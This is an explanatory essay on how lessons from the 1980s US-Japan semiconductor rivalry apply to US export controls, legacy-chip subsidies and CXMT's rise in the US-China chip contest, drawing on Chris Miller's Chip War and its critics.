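Miller told Smith that Japan's other error was neglecting software. Intel's processors became the standard for personal computers because they worked with Microsoft's Windows. Nvidia makes excellent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI systems, but Miller thinks its real advantage is CUDA, the programming interface it spent years and billions of dollars developing. Programmers who have learned CUDA and written their code for it have a strong reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips, even if a competitor sells cheaper ones.

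DRAM, which customers bought mainly on price, offered no such protection. Miller called it "a bad niche for a country with higher costs than all of its neighbors."

Miller was explaining Japan's decline at that point and did not extend the argument to China, but the book shows how it would apply. Xi Jinping has complained that Windows can only be paired with Intel chips, which left most Chinese computers dependent on two American companies. Miller also cites a Chinese study estimating that Nvidia had designed as many as 95 percent of the GPUs in Chinese servers running AI. He thought in 2022 that China would need half a decade to design competitive chips and the software around them, and much longer to manufacture the chips at home.

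The software lesson has exceptions. TSMC, which Miller described in 2026 as the most valuable listed company in Asia, sells manufacturing, as do many of its suppliers. He told the same audience that nobody could make AI chips without equipment from Tokyo Electron and materials from Shin-Etsu, both Japanese companies. These companies are protected because their products are hard to make. Luck also played a large part in Intel's success. Miller writes in *Chip War* that Intel's design won because IBM's first personal computer happened to use it, "not because it was the best."

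Programmers got into the habit of writing for Intel's chips by accident, but a government can try to create such a habit deliberately. Miller pointed out to Smith that electronics was the only major part of China's economy where officials had not put heavy pressure on companies to buy Chinese. He wondered whether Beijing might start telling firms to use domestic chips even when they were worse. Those firms would lose performance, but Chinese programmers would have a reason to write for Chinese chips. Japan never had that option on the same scale, because its chipmakers needed American computer companies as customers.

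Miller drew a different conclusion for the United States from the same history. Smith observed that Intel had escaped Japanese competition by opening a new market, as Nvidia later did with AI. Miller agreed that helping established companies is a poor long-term strategy. He wanted the research money in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, to give startups access to expensive tools and make prototypes cheaper to build.

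### Older chips

Miller has warned about China's push into legacy chips since the book came out. These chips are made with older processes, usually 28 nanometers and above, and go into cars, appliances and weapons. Principus' extracts include his concern that subsidies will win China market share in the parts of the industry that don't require the most advanced technology. In his January 2023 talk, he called China's expansion in older logic chips "a big risk" because the companies building the plants had large subsidies and had given little thought to whether the plants would ever make money.

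In these warnings, Miller uses solar power as the precedent and does not make the obvious comparison with Japan. When Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, was lobbying Washington about Chinese subsidies, China had already driven American solar panel makers out of business, and the fear was that chips would be next.

This warning is in some tension with what Miller says about profit. If companies that ignore profit eventually fail, China's legacy chip plants should be mainly China's problem. But they could do a lot of damage before they fail. Japan's lead in DRAM was temporary, but most of the American producers it drove out never came back. If Western suppliers of legacy chips closed, carmakers that relied on them would be hurt even if the Chinese suppliers were losing money.

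The chip shortage of 2021 gave an idea of how much damage a cutoff could do. A car can contain more than a thousand chips, and a manufacturer can't ship it if one is missing. Carmakers built an estimated 7.7 million fewer cars that year than they could have and lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue. Miller thinks the shortage was unintentional and happened mainly because carmakers canceled orders early in the pandemic and then wanted them back.

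In his talk for RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* (2026), Miller used the case of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, to show that legacy chips already serve as geopolitical leverage. Nexperia lost access to its own packaging plants in China, and car production suffered on several continents. The case supports his point about dependence better than his point about subsidies, because the disruption came from Nexperia's reliance on packaging in China, not from cheap Chinese competition.

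### Export controls

Japan is not a very useful precedent for export controls. The price floors, tariffs and market-access demands of the 1980s concerned what Japan sold and how much it bought, while Japanese firms remained able to buy American technology.

The United States did withhold technology from Japanese companies in one later case. In the 1990s, it shut Nikon and Canon out of its national laboratories' research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits. Both companies decided not to build EUV machines. ASML got access to the research and became the only manufacturer. Miller presents this as part of the history of lithography, but it also explains the origin of one of the choke points now used against China.

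The Biden administration announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China a few days after *Chip War* appeared in October 2022. Miller gave Smith three reasons why the controls had not surprised him. First, Washington was worried about a Chinese attack on Taiwan within the decade and had few other ways to slow China's military progress in that time. Second, Chinese companies such as the memory maker YMTC were catching up with the help of imported tools. Third, only threatening controls seemed pointless after the threat of sanctions had failed to keep Russia out of Ukraine.

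Miller expected the controls on chipmaking machines to be especially hard to get around. ASML makes only dozens of its most advanced machines a year, moving one takes several airplanes, and the company's staff stay on site to keep it running. Copying one would be easier than inventing it but still very hard, because the parts have to work together reliably. The laser in an EUV machine has 457,329 components, so if each failed once a year, something would break about every 69 seconds.

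The usual objection to export controls is that they push China to make everything itself. Miller thinks this gets the order of events wrong, since Chinese leaders had been spending heavily to end their reliance on American chips since at least 2014. That is a good answer about Beijing's motives, but controls also change the incentives of Chinese companies. A Chinese phone maker that could buy the best foreign chips had little reason to help a domestic supplier improve. Miller himself wrote in the book that American pressure might bring Chinese chipmakers more government support than they would otherwise have had.

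In his review of *Chip War*, Flamm makes a more basic objection. Miller says that people overstate how much Western export controls slowed the Soviet Union, but when discussing China, he writes that such restrictions "could also be a devastatingly powerful weapon." Flamm says the reader "is left wondering what changed."

The book's answer is that the industry became much more concentrated. Three companies now supply most chip-design software, and only ASML makes EUV machines, so a few governments can block a step that everyone needs. In Miller's account, the Soviet policy of copying stolen chips had also already done much of the damage. Controls could therefore matter a great deal now even if they mattered little then. But this explains only why they might work, and in the book's clear examples of success, Jinhua and Huawei, the controls each involved a single company.

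The Soviet record also offers weaker support than Miller's argument requires. Flamm cites declassified CIA reports which estimated that the Soviets obtained enough foreign equipment and materials for their military needs, at very high cost, while civilian industry faced shortages. In the mid-1980s, American intelligence found bugs in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow with circuits that impressed its own engineers. If controls mostly hurt civilians, the military case for them is weak. AI may be different, because an AI data center needs many thousands of chips, which are harder to obtain in secret than the handful needed for a typewriter bug.

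*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted sales to Communist countries, and finds that its controls failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. It finds that today's controls are just as leaky and that China is better at exploiting the leaks than the Soviet Union was. It also finds that such controls tend to expand over time, which weakens enforcement and strains alliances.

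Miller would accept some of this. He told Smith that enforcement was a game of whack-a-mole against shell companies, and in 2026 he noted that every Russian drone captured in Ukraine had contained foreign components. His argument about smuggling applies to lithography machines but not to chips, which fit in a suitcase. In 2023 he also advised against major new controls, particularly on older technology that China could more easily replace. He thought Washington had found a "sweet spot" where the controls slowed China's most advanced work but Chinese companies still spent billions on other American chips, which helped pay for American research.

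The controls on chips themselves were narrow in that period. Miller said in January 2023 that the only type of chip the United States barred from China was the GPU used to train AI, and that Chinese companies could still use such chips in data centers abroad. In April 2026 he judged that the limits on advanced chips remained "broadly intact" under President Trump, with support from both parties, and that policy had changed less than the headlines suggested.

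He also said then that executives at Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek regarded access to high-end AI chips as their most pressing problem. He thinks this is one reason Chinese firms have favored open models, which customers can run on their own hardware. But the shortage can't all be due to export controls, because by Miller's account American AI companies were also short of computing power and were apologizing to users for it.

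By 2026, Miller's view of China's drive for independence had changed more than his view of the controls. In the book he called technological independence a "pipe dream," even for the United States, and he still thought complete self-sufficiency was probably futile. But he now said that China had reduced its dependence substantially more than the United States, Europe or Japan had, because it had been willing to subsidize the effort and accept worse chips for its own technology companies. American imports from Taiwan were higher than ever.

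## How have others applied the Japanese case to China, and where do they say it fails?

*Chip War* appeared three days before the Biden administration announced its export controls on October 7, 2022, so nobody can credit the book with prompting them. Congress has since asked Miller for advice. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026), which reports to Congress, introduces him in a witness biography by citing the book and its two prizes. Miller's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), covered computing power, electricity and engineering talent but did not mention the Japanese chip war.

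Miller also helped to run a call for policy ideas with the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, along with Noah Smith and ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider. It produced four memos on legacy chips, starting with the Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*. None of the contributors cites the 1980s conflict with Japan. They take their precedents from elsewhere:

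- One wants to shut Chinese legacy chips out of the American market, even when they arrive inside cars or appliances. The models are the ban on imports from Xinjiang and the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.
- Another would lend design software and chipmaking tools to friendly countries, as the United States lent arms to Britain under Lend-Lease.
- A third would let Chinese engineers run the latest American design software only on servers in the United States, where Washington could cut them off.
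- A fourth suggests standard designs for basic chips and a government stockpile like the one for oil.

The plan for shutting out Chinese chips would have benefited most from the Japanese case. It relies mainly on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets Washington punish unfair foreign trade practices. American chipmakers used the same law against Japan in 1985, and the case led to price floors that hurt American computer makers and probably helped Samsung. The plan's main goal is to get new factories built in third countries, so the rise of another Samsung might count as a success, but American buyers would again pay more.

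Enforcement would also be harder than in 1986. A 25 percent tariff imposed in 2018 cut direct imports of Chinese chips by about 72 percent, but most Chinese chips probably enter the United States inside other products, where customs officers can't easily find them.

Two members of Congress did not cite the Japanese case even in a letter about DRAM. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) summarizes the July 2026 letter, in which John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, urged the commerce secretary not to let American companies buy Chinese memory chips. They warned of a Chinese strategy of "destroying profitability" to dominate industries, citing solar panels, steel, telecommunications equipment and electric vehicles. They mentioned Japan only as an ally to work with.

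### An ally and a rival

Paul Nadeau, who teaches at Temple University's Japan campus, compares the two conflicts in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, which The Japan Times also published in February 2023. While looking for Miller's book, he had found Fred Warshofsky's 1989 book, also called *Chip War*, in which the challenger was Japan. Many of the complaints are similar. Americans accused Japan of dumping and of closing its market, and they accuse China of subsidies, forced technology transfer and espionage. In both conflicts, they worried about weapons that depended on foreign parts.

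Japan was a treaty ally without China's military ambitions, and America's rival was the Soviet Union. Ishihara's threat to sell memory chips to Moscow was alarming only because Moscow was the enemy. China openly links its chip industry to military modernization, and Nadeau argues that this has changed the aim of American policy. In the 1980s the United States needed only to regain its lead, whereas the Biden administration concluded that it had to hold China back. He thinks such a policy needs a stated goal, partly so that allies know what they are joining. He cites reports that the Dutch hesitated over the export controls because they judged the threat from China differently.

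Nadeau is less convincing when he says that the United States avoided industrial policy in its conflict with Japan. The US government paid half the cost of SEMATECH and used the 1986 agreement to manage prices and market shares.

In *Chipperdämmerung*, a hostile review of *Chip War* in Law & Liberty, David Goldman questions whether better chips bring military power at all. He doesn't discuss the rivalry with Japan, but his argument bears on Miller's claim that American power in the 1990s came from renewed dominance in chips. Goldman says that China's missiles and satellite sensors run on older chips, which it can make at home, and that how a country uses its technology matters more than how advanced the technology is. He points out that France and Germany had about the same length of railway in 1870, but Germany had learned to move troops by rail.

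Miller's Gulf War example partly fits this view, since the Paveway was a Vietnam-era bomb with improved electronics. But Goldman also criticized Miller for sharing Silicon Valley's bias toward "futuristic AI applications," and that criticism has not held up, because AI data centers now drive the world market for memory.

### Who wanted the fight?

American chipmakers started the trade conflict with Japan, but Washington drew them into the one with China against their wishes, according to *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown, 2020). In the 1980s, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for tariffs, limits on Japanese exports and help reaching a target share of Japan's market. In 2018 and 2019, it opposed the tariffs on Chinese chips and the export controls on Huawei.

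The main reason was money. American chip companies had little to lose in Japan, where they had been stuck at little more than 10 percent of the market. By the time of the conflict with China, they earned more than a third of their revenue from sales to companies there.

Tariffs had also become much less effective. The American share of the world's chip imports fell from 27 percent in 1995 to 5 percent in 2019, because most of the factories that put chips into phones and computers were now in Asia. The United States therefore restricted what Chinese companies could buy. Its first attempt failed because Huawei bought chips from Taiwan and South Korea instead. In 2020 the United States barred foreign chipmakers from using American tools to make chips for Huawei.

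The industry was also divided in the 1980s. American toolmakers opposed the 1985 case against Japan because Japanese orders were keeping them in business. One of their officials said they had no orders at all from American chipmakers. In 2020 toolmakers again opposed Washington's policy, which this time restricted their own sales.

Bown wrote before the memory shortage of 2026, which has led Apple and other American technology companies to want to buy Chinese memory. Legislators such as Moolenaar and Whitesides want to stop them. Computer makers also faced high DRAM prices in the late 1980s, but they had no Chinese supplier to turn to.

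### A Chinese reading

In *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.*, Peking University researcher He Pengyu draws a lesson from Japan that is nearly the opposite of Miller's. The article, published in the *Beijing Cultural Review* in January 2025, is an independent reading of the history, not a reply to Miller.

His account of Japan's rise begins with pocket calculators. In the 1960s and 1970s, Japanese calculator companies imported most of their chips from the United States, where manufacturers cared more about mainframe computers. The quality was uneven, so the calculator companies turned to Japanese chipmakers and pressed them for lower prices, faster deliveries and new models. The chipmakers learned from this to produce cheaply and in volume.

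It also led them to a different technology. Most American firms made early memory chips with a design called NMOS. Japanese firms took a risk on CMOS, which pairs two kinds of transistor so that a circuit uses very little power when it isn't switching. Low power was valuable in a calculator, and large sales helped cover the cost of development. As memory chips became denser, their power consumption began to matter too, and by then most of the CMOS expertise was in Japan. Goldman separately complains that Miller's book leaves out CMOS. If He Pengyu is right, this omission leaves a gap in Miller's explanation of Japan's success, which stresses quality, cheap capital and attention to customers.

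In this account, Japan declined because it pursued technical perfection and neglected mass-market chips, including those for personal computers, phones and cars. Its government also retreated by signing two "unequal" agreements with Washington, although the article concedes that military dependence left Tokyo few alternatives. The article advises China to keep expanding legacy production and to make market dominance an explicit goal. It also suggests that China could cut off other countries' supply of legacy chips in response to American controls on advanced ones.

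The best evidence for this strategy comes from Chinese toolmakers. When Chinese companies built new legacy plants after the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021, they bought more domestic equipment, partly because they feared further sanctions. By 2024, annual sales at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, were on track to exceed ten times their 2017 level. Legacy plants thus gave Chinese toolmakers customers and experience that could later help with advanced chips.

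The explanation of Japan's fall is weaker. The 1986 agreement raised Japanese producers' profits, and DRAM, which they lost to lower-cost Korean firms, was itself a mass-market chip. Expanding output might not have saved them from those firms. China, however, often has the lower costs, so the advice may still suit it.

### CXMT and the memory shortage

The closest Chinese counterpart to the Japanese DRAM makers is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). It took 9 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to the research firm Counterpoint's figures in Park Ji-eun's Korean report *China's CXMT Takes 9% of DRAM in the Third Quarter* (2026). Samsung had 38 percent, SK Hynix 29 percent and Micron 21 percent. CXMT is still far from dominating the market as Japanese firms did in 1986, when they held 75 percent.

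CXMT's revenue in that quarter was nevertheless more than seven times that of the same quarter of 2025, at 118.7 billion yuan, or about $17.8 billion. *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit as AI-driven DRAM shortages fuel earnings* (Li, 2026) reports that the company expected a profit of almost $20 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same months of 2025.

Most of the increase came from higher prices across the market. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) reports that world DRAM revenue rose by 369 percent in a year to nearly $200 billion, while shipments grew by only about 4 percent. If CXMT had kept the same market share, its revenue would have grown to about 4.7 times its earlier level. Its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, also credited new capacity and a larger proportion of usable chips, according to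 *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings as homegrown computing push gains* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

In 1985, unlike today, prices were collapsing and Japanese and American companies were both losing money. CXMT's gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 89.5 percent, so chips it sold for $100 cost about $10.50 to make. At that margin, it would make little sense to accuse CXMT of selling below cost. If prices fell by 80 percent and costs stayed the same, CXMT would still receive nearly twice its production cost. But DRAM prices fell by 95 percent in the mid-1980s, and after a drop that large it would receive less than half its production cost.

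This makes 2026 a poor test of Miller's warning about chasing market share without profit. CXMT was losing money a year earlier, and only a return to ordinary prices would show whether it has become a sound business. That may take a while. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that price increases slowed sharply in the fourth quarter, but that industry sources expected the supply gap to widen in 2027. Meanwhile, CXMT is expanding its capacity, as DRAM makers did just before the crash of 1985.

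The high prices make 1988 a better comparison than 1985. CXMT resembles the Samsung of that time, a newcomer that probably benefited from the high prices after the 1986 agreement. Bown puts South Korea's share of American chip imports at roughly 8 percent in 1988 and 15 percent in 1989, although a change in customs categories makes the size of the jump uncertain. CXMT has likewise had a chance to pay for new factories out of profits instead of relying on the state.

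However, Samsung had a license from Micron, and the United States welcomed it as an alternative to Japan. CXMT is on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and starting in 2027, a law passed in 2022 will bar the federal government and its contractors from buying CXMT's chips for critical uses. Moolenaar and Whitesides also want tighter limits on the company's access to American technology.

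Chinese chipmakers can still buy many foreign tools. At a House hearing described in Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations urged the United States to restrict all equipment capable of advanced production. CXMT seems to be preparing for such restrictions. Li (2026) reports in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26, accelerates server memory and China-made* that the company is speeding up its tests of Chinese-made tools while it moves further into memory for servers.

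### The two cases side by side

The Japanese figures in this table come from Miller and Irwin. For China, the home market figure comes from Bown, the tools figure from Miller, and the state funding figure from the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

| | Japan in the 1980s | China |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the US | Treaty ally | Military rival |
| Home market | About a quarter of world chip consumption | More than half by 2012, much of it for devices assembled there |
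| Tools | 70% of world lithography sales by the end of the decade | 1% of world chipmaking tools around 2022 |
| State funding | $200 million over four years for the VLSI program | $150 billion announced |
| Main products | DRAM | Legacy chips, with DRAM and AI chips growing |

The alliance gave Washington unusual influence over Japan. Tokyo agreed to monitor its companies' prices, and it did not retaliate when Reagan imposed tariffs in 1987. Beijing retaliated against the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 but spared American integrated circuits and chipmaking machines, presumably because Chinese factories needed them. As China learns to make its own, it has less reason to spare American ones.

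China's announced state funding of $150 billion is 75 times the American industry's highest estimate of Japanese aid, $2 billion for 1976 to 1982, without adjusting for inflation. But the chip industry has also grown, and $150 billion is less than the world's DRAM sales in a single quarter of 2026. Actual spending may also differ from the announced amount, and some of the support is hard to see. Bown cites an OECD study that found Chinese chipmakers benefiting from state investors who accepted lower returns than private investors would. A company with such investors could survive a long period of low profits, so it might not fail as soon as Japan's experience suggests.

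The Japanese precedent fits AI chips less well, because Washington now wants to limit how much computing power China can obtain, whether or not Chinese chip companies make a profit. China also starts from a much weaker position than Japan did. Miller told the Senate that, by median estimates, China's capacity to make chips more advanced than 7 nanometers would be less than 5 percent of the West's in 2026 and 2027.

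Memory remains part of this contest because AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM chips stacked to move data faster. In late 2025 Huawei imported most or all of its HBM from South Korea. If CXMT could make enough HBM, it would remove one of China's main bottlenecks in AI, even if its share of the whole DRAM market stayed small. Counterpoint expects the Korean firms to keep their lead in HBM and thinks CXMT's overall share could fall as they sell more of the next generation.

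AI also lets China use inferior chips in a way that Japan's competitors in DRAM could not. A data center can make up for slower processors by using more of them. This takes more electricity, but Miller regards electricity as a Chinese advantage. He Pengyu likewise argues that better design and packaging can get more computing power from older manufacturing processes. If China produces enough AI chips to export, American companies might again have to compete with cheap Asian chips. Miller told the senators that below-market exports were a real concern, but he saw little evidence that China was close to catching up.
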